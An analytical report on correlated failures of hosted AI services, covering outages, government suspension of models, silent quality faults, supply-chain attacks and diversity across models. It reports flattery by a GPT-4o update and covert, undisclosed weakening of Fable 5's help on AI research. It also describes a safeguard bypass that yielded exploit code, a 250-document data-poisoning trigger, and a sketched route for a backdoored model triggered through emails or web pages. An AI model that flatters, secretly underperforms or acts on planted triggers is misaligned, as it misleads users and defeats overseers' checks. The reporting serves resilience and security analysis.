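Willison (2026) quotes the document SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public, according to which Anthropic rents capacity in both data centres, including Colossus 2, where SpaceX trains its next Grok model. Axios's report that xAI would keep running on Colossus 2 suggested instead that the two rivals would use separate supercomputers with the same owner. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under agreements that run to May 2029. In *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX's IPO Filing*, Weinberg and Wayt estimate that these agreements are worth about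 $40 billion.

A company that keeps Grok as a fallback for Claude therefore relies partly on one company's facilities for both. Whether a single accident could stop both depends on what the buildings and machines share, such as power lines or network connections. The contract adds a commercial risk, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice. That is far more warning than a technical failure gives, but replacing so much capacity in three months would be difficult.

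ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's other suppliers, so losing the Memphis site would not necessarily stop Claude everywhere.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

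Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under its powers over exports of sensitive technology. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

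Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. It announced this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers had a few hours' warning at most. Its other models all stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent of its less powerful ones.

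The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If providers build such controls, a similar order could cut off only non-American users, which would make relying on a US provider riskier for them.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised them only to restore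 access as quickly as possible. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts 19 days from suspension to return.

The service was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often, and those requests now went to Opus 4.8 instead. After 7 July, subscribers on most plans had to pay for Fable 5 through separate usage credits.

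The withdrawal's cost to customers is hard to estimate. Anthropic apologised for the disruption without estimating it, and Kahn and Bove reported mainly on politics and investors. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which probably counts everyone who could have used it. The model had been out for three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and they could return to the model they had used the week before. If the same order had come a year after release, thousands of products would have been using the model, and its predecessors might already have been retired.

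Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. In its tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others could repeat the test on the competitors' models it named. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make safeguards that resist every bypass, and that the same standard would in practice halt new releases by every leading developer. If Anthropic is right, a second provider offers customers little protection against a government that applies the standard consistently, because both providers' newest models could become unavailable at the same time.

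The order applied to the models wherever they ran, so Anthropic could not restore service by moving customers to another data centre or cloud, the way it might after a power failure.

Governments can also cut off a provider's customers. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over what the military could do with them. In March, the Pentagon barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. The models worked normally throughout, but many users had to find substitutes at the same time.

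### The morning of 3 September

As far as anyone has established, ordinary technical problems caused the outages of 3 September. The times below are in UTC and combine the companies' incident records with what OpenAI told WIRED. 13:30 UTC was 6:30 a.m. in California and 9:30 a.m. in New York.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and for API customers |
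| 13:41 | Anthropic announces that it has found the cause of Claude's errors |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI, affecting ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 15:25 | Most Claude models are back to normal, except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| 17:07 | Grok is working again |

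Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's errors. If OpenAI's fix at 15:17 worked immediately for most users, the period when a customer could have found all three failing was closer to 34 minutes.

All three outages may have been partial. OpenAI said its outage affected some users. Anthropic reported raised error rates, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's updates, lists seven affected models, including both versions of Fable then available. Users could fall back on older models in June, but this time Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were also affected.

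Customers who relied on official notices also learned of the trouble late. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) puts OpenAI's first notice at 14:58, 15 minutes after the routing error began. OpenAI warned in its incident record that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

There is little evidence of serious harm from AI outages. During overlapping outages of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa posted a notice saying it had seen no direct effect on its campus. One university proves little, but the CrowdStrike crash directly disrupted airlines and hospitals the morning it happened.

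### Was there a common cause?

SpaceX gave the clearest explanation. It blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). It did not name those partners or say what caused the outage. Anthropic attributed Claude's errors to infrastructure issues, Ticong reports, and declined to tell WIRED anything more.

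Claude's errors probably came from Memphis, though neither company has confirmed it. Anthropic was renting a very large amount of capacity there, and Claude and Grok failed within seven minutes of each other. Most Claude models recovered well before Grok, as one would expect given that Anthropic could move work to other suppliers. But Claude could also fail for reasons unrelated to SpaceX. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude's API was unavailable for roughly 20 hours in the 90 days to late April, before the Memphis contract.

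ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect with the other two. It began 80 minutes after Claude's, and an OpenAI spokesperson blamed a routing error, which kept requests from reaching the right computers. People usually suspect the big cloud and network services in such cases, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also found nothing in the companies' status information to establish a shared cloud or network failure.

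Some users suggested a cascade instead, in which people who could not reach Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Tauschek considers this possible and adds that software can make it worse, because many programs automatically repeat a failed request or send it to another provider. ChatGPT failed after the others had been down for more than an hour, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI's fix was in place by 15:17, when Grok and some Claude models were still down and their users still had reason to switch. A simple overload should have lasted as long as the extra demand. Extra traffic might still have exposed a routing fault that OpenAI then repaired.

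Tauschek cites a report by the technology site Ars Technica that complaints about Google's Gemini and failed requests to its API rose sharply between about 14:45 and 15:15, almost exactly the 34 minutes between the start of OpenAI's routing error and its fix. ChatGPT's users may have moved to Gemini and slowed it down, or both services may have had trouble on the same part of the network. Google recorded no incident on its public status page.

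Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that morning that outages were common but that it was unusual for all three services to go down together. A rough calculation shows how unusual. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time, about the rate Anthropic reported for Claude in the spring. If the three fail independently, they will all be down together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours = about half a minute a year

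An overlap of 93 minutes would then be an extraordinary coincidence. But if Claude and Grok always failed together, they would count as one service, and the overlap with ChatGPT would come to

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours = about 53 minutes a year

Claude and Grok don't always fail together, so the real figure lies between the two. Outages also tend to cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, so both calculations understate the chance of overlap. A shared data centre would therefore explain most of what was unusual about 3 September, and ChatGPT's outage that day may have been a coincidence.

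### How often AI services fail

The most widely quoted figures on AI outages come from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports about four AI services and two cloud platforms from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" each time a service's reports for the day exceeded ten times its daily median. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI services had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

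| Service | High-disruption days, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini | 7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |

Excluding Claude, the total for early 2026 was 12, compared with no more than 6 a year earlier. Claude therefore accounted for most of the eightfold rise.

Ookla's definition also accounts for some of Claude's 39 high-disruption days. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. Suppose a service's median is 100 reports a day, so that a high-disruption day needs more than 1,000. If the service then grows to ten times as many users and stays equally reliable, an ordinary day will bring about 1,000 reports, and even a small fault will push it over the limit. ChatGPT's median was already high, so it had only two high-disruption days in the quarter, although it accounted for four of the five largest days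 in the data, including one with roughly 68,000 reports.

User growth doesn't fully explain the increase in reports. Reports about Claude nearly tripled from February to March 2026, but even 80-fold annual growth would take a whole quarter to triple the number of users. The 20 lost hours that Uptime Institute cites are independent evidence of real trouble because they come from the provider's own records. They put availability at about 99.05%, while a service at 99.9%, a common target for business software, would have lost about two hours.

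Complaints are a poor substitute for such records in other ways. NoCode.tech points out that they measure how often people had enough trouble to visit Downdetector, not whether the provider's servers were working. Some of that trouble may come from the user's own network or from a cloud the service relies on. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes the disruptions to rapid growth, cloud failures and the complexity of long automated tasks, but complaint counts cannot separate these causes. They also miss much business use, because software such as an insurer's claims program does not file a complaint when its requests fail.

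Ookla's total counts each service's bad days separately, so two services that fail on the same day add as much to it as two that fail a month apart. The figures therefore show that the chance of losing a given service rose, at least for Claude's users, but not whether failures became more correlated.

### How the AI failures compare with the 2024 crash

| Event | Duration | What users lost | What ended it |
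|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike crash, July 2024 | About ten days until sensor numbers were almost normal | All use of 8.5 million computers | Repairs by hand, then an automatic repair |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days | Two models, for all customers | A government decision |
| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | 6 hours 42 minutes, in two waves | ChatGPT, Codex and the API, for some users | Recovery of a supplier's network |
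| Grok, 3 September 2026 | 3 hours 37 minutes | Grok on the web, in apps and through the API | Recovery of the Memphis data centre |
| Claude, 3 September 2026 | 2 hours 53 minutes | Reliable answers from seven models | A central fix |
| ChatGPT and Codex, 3 September 2026 | 2 hours 12 minutes, with a fix after 34 minutes | Both services, for some users | A central fix |

The technical failures at AI providers all ended the same day because the broken systems belonged to the provider or its suppliers. In another outage, OpenAI sent out a configuration update that didn't match the version of an internal service already in use, and people could not log in. CrowdStrike's fault was also a mismatch between new settings and older code, but its customers spent days restarting computers by hand. OpenAI's customers could log in again by 5 a.m. California time the same morning and had nothing to repair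 on their own machines.

More people use the leading AI services than had computers crash in the CrowdStrike failure, but each user has lost less in AI outages because their computer still worked. A doctor who cannot reach Claude can still write a patient's notes without it. That difference will shrink as organisations hand over whole tasks to AI and stop employing people who can do them unaided.

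The June withdrawal lasted longer than the repair of the CrowdStrike crash and could have lasted indefinitely, since no engineer could end it. It did comparatively little visible damage because a slightly older model could do most of the same work. Customers who reached Fable 5 through a general model name could switch by changing one line in their settings, but those who bought a finished product had to wait for its maker to switch.

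Users also have some work left to do after the provider repairs the service. Tauschek notes that a failed request from an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can interrupt minutes of work and leave a set of changes half-finished. An agent that loses its model while moving customer records from one database to another may have copied some and deleted others. Once the service returns, somebody has to find out where the agent stopped, because restarting the task could duplicate the records it had already moved.

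## When a shared AI model is changed or tampered with

An AI agent that loses its model halfway through a task at least stops. If the model gets worse, the agent carries on, and so does every other program that calls the same model. The provider could cause this by accident, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty file, or an intruder could cause it, as in NotPetya.

### How a provider changes a hosted model

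The answer a customer receives depends on more than the model's weights. In a product such as ChatGPT, the provider adds standing instructions to each request, such as how long an answer should be. Filters check requests and answers for dangerous content. Serving software sends the request to a suitable computer, runs the weights on its chips, and picks the words of the answer one at a time. The provider can change any of these.

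A provider usually changes a model's weights by training it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a common method. The model writes answers to a prompt, several scoring rules called reward signals rate them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One update often combines many small changes that engineers have tested separately.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

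On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. According to the Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

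OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model further toward flattery.

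The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

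The small trial was a kind of staged rollout, in which an update goes to a small group first. This helps only if a fault makes that group's results look worse, as a crashed computer does within minutes. The trial failed because it measured users' approval, and users were unusually likely to approve of the new version, so the fault made the results look better. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar weakness, since every test rule had a wildcard in the field where the value was missing.

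OpenAI watched users' reactions for two days after the rollout and by Sunday 27 April was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle, so users who noticed a change in tone that weekend had no notice to check it against.

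### Three faults in Claude's serving software

In August 2025 Anthropic's customers began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the problem to three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer documents. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among servers, and the proportion peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got repeated poor answers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

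The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or introduced mistakes into code.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose the next piece of text, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software selects from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these faster, and the bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely candidate of all. A workaround had hidden the problem since December 2024, but engineers removed it in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

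According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the first of three faults lasted 30 days, from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules made the faults harder to find by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Symptoms also differed between machines, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

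InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for each part of a program. His criticism is reasonable for the step that selects words, but a simple test might have missed this bug too, because the bug came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

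Customers who bought the same models through other companies' clouds were largely unaffected. The first fault reached 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not occur on either service. Access to the same weights through a second cloud provider would therefore have protected a customer against these faults, but it would not protect against a bad change to the weights themselves.

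### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Programmers complained about Claude Code again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the product. Customers who called the same models directly through the API noticed no difference, because none of the changes altered the model weights or the software that serves the models.

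On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits had made the program look frozen. The change was unpopular, but Anthropic told users about it in the product. It reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change was harder to notice. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. From 26 March a bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later step of the session. The model kept working but no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test did not catch the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause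 and fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After more complaints, the company ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) provides some outside support for this diagnosis, describing a user who blamed the demand for brevity, among other things, for making the model skip rereading its sources. The user's workaround improved the results.

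### Fable 5's visible and invisible limits

A provider may also deliberately weaken some answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would give less effective help with some work on building advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its rules.

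Researchers protested within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes a company statement that flagged requests would now go openly to the older model Opus 4.8. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had written in its account of the Claude Code faults that it never intentionally degraded its models.

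The critics had learned of the hidden limits from Anthropic's own document. The limits affected 0.03% of traffic, about one request in 3,300, so users might have needed a long time to discover them by comparing answers. The case shows that a hosted model can be made to perform worse on a chosen subject while it behaves normally elsewhere. Unlike Anthropic, an intruder who did this would not publish it.

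Users complained again after Fable 5 returned on 1 July from its suspension by the US government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some found the model worse than before, with basic biology questions blocked and coding tasks more restricted. Coding was indeed more restricted, because Anthropic had added a security filter during the suspension. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions since the day of release. A new filter in August reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The filters in place in July can explain that month's complaints without any change to the weights, and users saw a notice whenever a filter diverted their request.

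### Why a silent fault lasts longer

A crash is immediately obvious. The two waves of errors that followed OpenAI's mismatched configuration update on 25 July 2026 lasted 51 and 34 minutes, but faults that only made answers worse took days or weeks to correct.

| Fault | What users noticed | Time until the provider reversed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's file, 2024 | Crashed computers | 78 minutes |
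| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattering answers | About 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | Some worse answers | 30 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limits, 2026 | Poorer code | 4 days |

The table includes only faults that somebody eventually found. If others went unnoticed, silent faults last even longer than these examples suggest.

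Each customer sees too few answers to recognise a small decline in accuracy. Suppose an insurer's model misreads 2% of claims, and a change at the provider raises this to 5%. Staff who check 100 claims should find about five mistakes instead of two. But even if nothing had changed, about one check in 20 would find five or more, so a single bad result is weak evidence of a decline. If staff checked 10,000 claims, they should find about 500 mistakes instead of 200, and chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than about 30. The provider handles enough requests to detect such a difference quickly, but it usually doesn't know which answers were right.

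Recovery is also harder. If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a day and the fault lasts 30 days, it will have misread 9,000 more claims than usual, scattered among 300,000. The provider can restore the old model in a day, but the insurer still has to find those claims. If it has kept the originals, it could run all 300,000 through the restored model and have staff check those where the answers differ. By then, customers whose claims it wrongly refused may have paid for repairs themselves or given up.

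However, a silent fault is usually less severe while it lasts. Even in the worst hour of August 2025, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers. Claude's users could keep working through that month, as hospitals and airlines could not during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Wrong answers spread over several weeks also don't create a sudden shortage of technicians or close every hospital in a region on one morning. They become dangerous where people act on each answer without checking it and cannot easily reverse their actions.

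### Attacks on the software around AI models

The confirmed attacks most like NotPetya have reached AI customers through the software they use to connect to models. The largest was the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a free program, called a gateway, that lets a company's software call many providers' models in the same way. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 97 million a month.

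A group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program developers use to look for security flaws. The group used login details stolen there to get into other projects, and eventually into LiteLLM's account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. On 24 March it published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. These versions collected passwords and digital keys, including those for cloud accounts and private code, from any computer that ran them.

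People and automated systems downloaded the altered versions of LiteLLM 46,996 times in the 46 minutes they were available, according to a count by Daniel Hnyk reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). LiteLLM was also a dependency of 2,337 other published packages, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the altered versions. A developer could therefore have installed an altered version without choosing LiteLLM, just as many of Kaseya's victims had never chosen Kaseya.

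Download counts are a poor measure of how many companies were affected, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports better evidence from the security firm Hudson Rock, which found an archive of stolen data linked to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack might have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build systems. The estimate for organisations agrees with Hudson Rock's figure, but the one for build systems is doubtful because it almost equals the 433,909 files in the archive, of which only 118,829 were records from build systems.

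The number of organisations is comparable to the more than 2,000 companies that NotPetya hit in Ukraine, but the immediate effects were very different. TeamPCP wanted to steal keys, so the victims' computers kept working. Removing the altered package did not disable the stolen keys, so each organisation had to work out which keys the package could have read and replace them. Until it did, the thieves could try them on other systems.

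Companies often use a gateway to switch to a second provider when the first fails. A customer that reached Claude and ChatGPT through the same copy of the LiteLLM gateway was protected against an outage at either, but it had added a risk shared by both, because one bad version of LiteLLM could expose its keys for both services.

An earlier theft followed a similar route. In August 2025 intruders used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Customers had given the chatbot standing access to their sales records, and the thieves used that access without changing what the chatbot wrote.

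### Poisoned training data

Neither theft changed the models. An attacker who wanted to change a model could try to poison its training data by planting documents that teach it a hidden behaviour. Developers collect much of this data from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to poison models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The experiment also tested 500 documents and 100, and 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up a far smaller share of its data, about 0.00016%. The result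 contradicted what researchers had often assumed, that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

If the number of documents needed stays the same as models grow, a larger training set offers little protection. But the experiment used models much smaller than the leading ones. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to insert subtle flaws into code may require many more documents. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant might also weaken the hidden behaviour.

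### A hidden trigger in a leading model

No provider has reported an attack in which somebody planted a backdoor in a leading model and then used it against many customers at once. Such an attack would resemble the M.E.Doc backdoor, which sat on customers' computers until it received a command. The provider would release the altered model as a normal update, and tests without the backdoor's trigger would not reveal the change. The attacker would later have to put the trigger where customers' systems would read it, such as in an email or on a web page.

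The attack would be harder to carry out than NotPetya, whose makers could reach every infected customer almost immediately. A trigger in a document works only when a model processes that document, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. An intruder who could edit the standing instructions the provider sends with every request could put the trigger there, but would then have to evade the provider's monitoring.

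The damage would depend on what customers allow the model to do. An altered model that only summarises claims can mislead the staff who read its summaries. One that runs as an agent with an administrator's password could delete files or change payments at every customer that has given it one. NotPetya had to steal administrators' passwords, but some companies now give them to AI agents so the agents can do their work.

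## Whether different AI models fail independently

If one provider has an outage or ships a bad update, another provider's model can take over. But models also make mistakes when their providers are working normally. A second model helps with those mistakes only if it gets different cases wrong, and software engineers learned forty years ago that this is risky to assume.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

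N-version programming is a way to protect a critical computer system from programmers' mistakes. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions, compares their results and uses the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 cases, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in 100 million cases. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways were using two such programs to control signals around Gothenburg.

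Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference version.

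Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and at least two programmers checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made.

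Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already acknowledged in the original paper that the programs were short, that most of the programmers had little work experience, and that the result covered a single application. They warned that the method might be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggested, but they did not call it useless.

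### Why separate versions fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that independently written programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let q(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so the chance that both fail is q(x)². To get the overall chance, average this over all the inputs the system receives:

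P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

E means the average and Var the variance. (E[q])² is the probability that both models fail if their failures are independent. Var(q) is the extra risk from differences in difficulty between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard and defeat half of all versions, while the rest defeat none.

| Event | Calculation | Chance |
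|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.1 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Two versions both fail, if failures are independent | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Two versions both fail, given the hard inputs | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 2.5% |

The two versions fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 in the variance formula used earlier for vendors.

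Voting doesn't help here. Each version is as likely to be wrong as right on a hard input, so a majority of three is also wrong half the time, and the system still fails on 5% of all inputs. If 60% of versions failed on each hard input, voting would raise the failure rate from 6% of all inputs with a single version to about 6.5% with a majority of three, and adding more versions would move it towards 10%.

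Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely. In an example they considered more reasonable, most inputs caused no versions to fail, and a few caused up to 10% of them to fail. Using five versions then reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold.

### The experiment repeated with AI

N-version programming remained rare partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, but AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding tools running 23 different models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 initial tests and went on to a million more.

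At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Geometry was again the main problem. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Several of the tools made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

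One very bad AI program, which failed 10,469 times, distorts the comparison with the students' programs. The AI programs failed together about four times as often as expected, compared with about ten times for the students', which may make the AI programs look more independent. But a program that fails so often will fail alongside others fairly often by chance, which raises the expected number of joint failures. Without that program, independence would predict only about 30.

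Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, the same bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, which makes voting look better than it was. Voting still helped, since 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and no group failed more than 419 times. It protected against a mistake made by one program but could not correct one that two of the three shared.

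*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among programs from different models achieved about 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, while voting among programs from a single model achieved less than 30%. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed, so a customer can't get programs that fail independently from one model by rewording the request.

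### How often models choose the same wrong answer

When one model checks another, it also matters whether they are wrong in the same way. If both misread the amount on an invoice, a difference between their figures alerts the staff, but the invoice goes through if the figures match.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure whether different models fail independently. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

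| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

The two chance figures differ because most of the Hugging Face questions offered ten answers and the Helm questions four.

After adjusting for other characteristics, models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, but Helm had too little information to test this. More accurate models also agreed more often in their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures.

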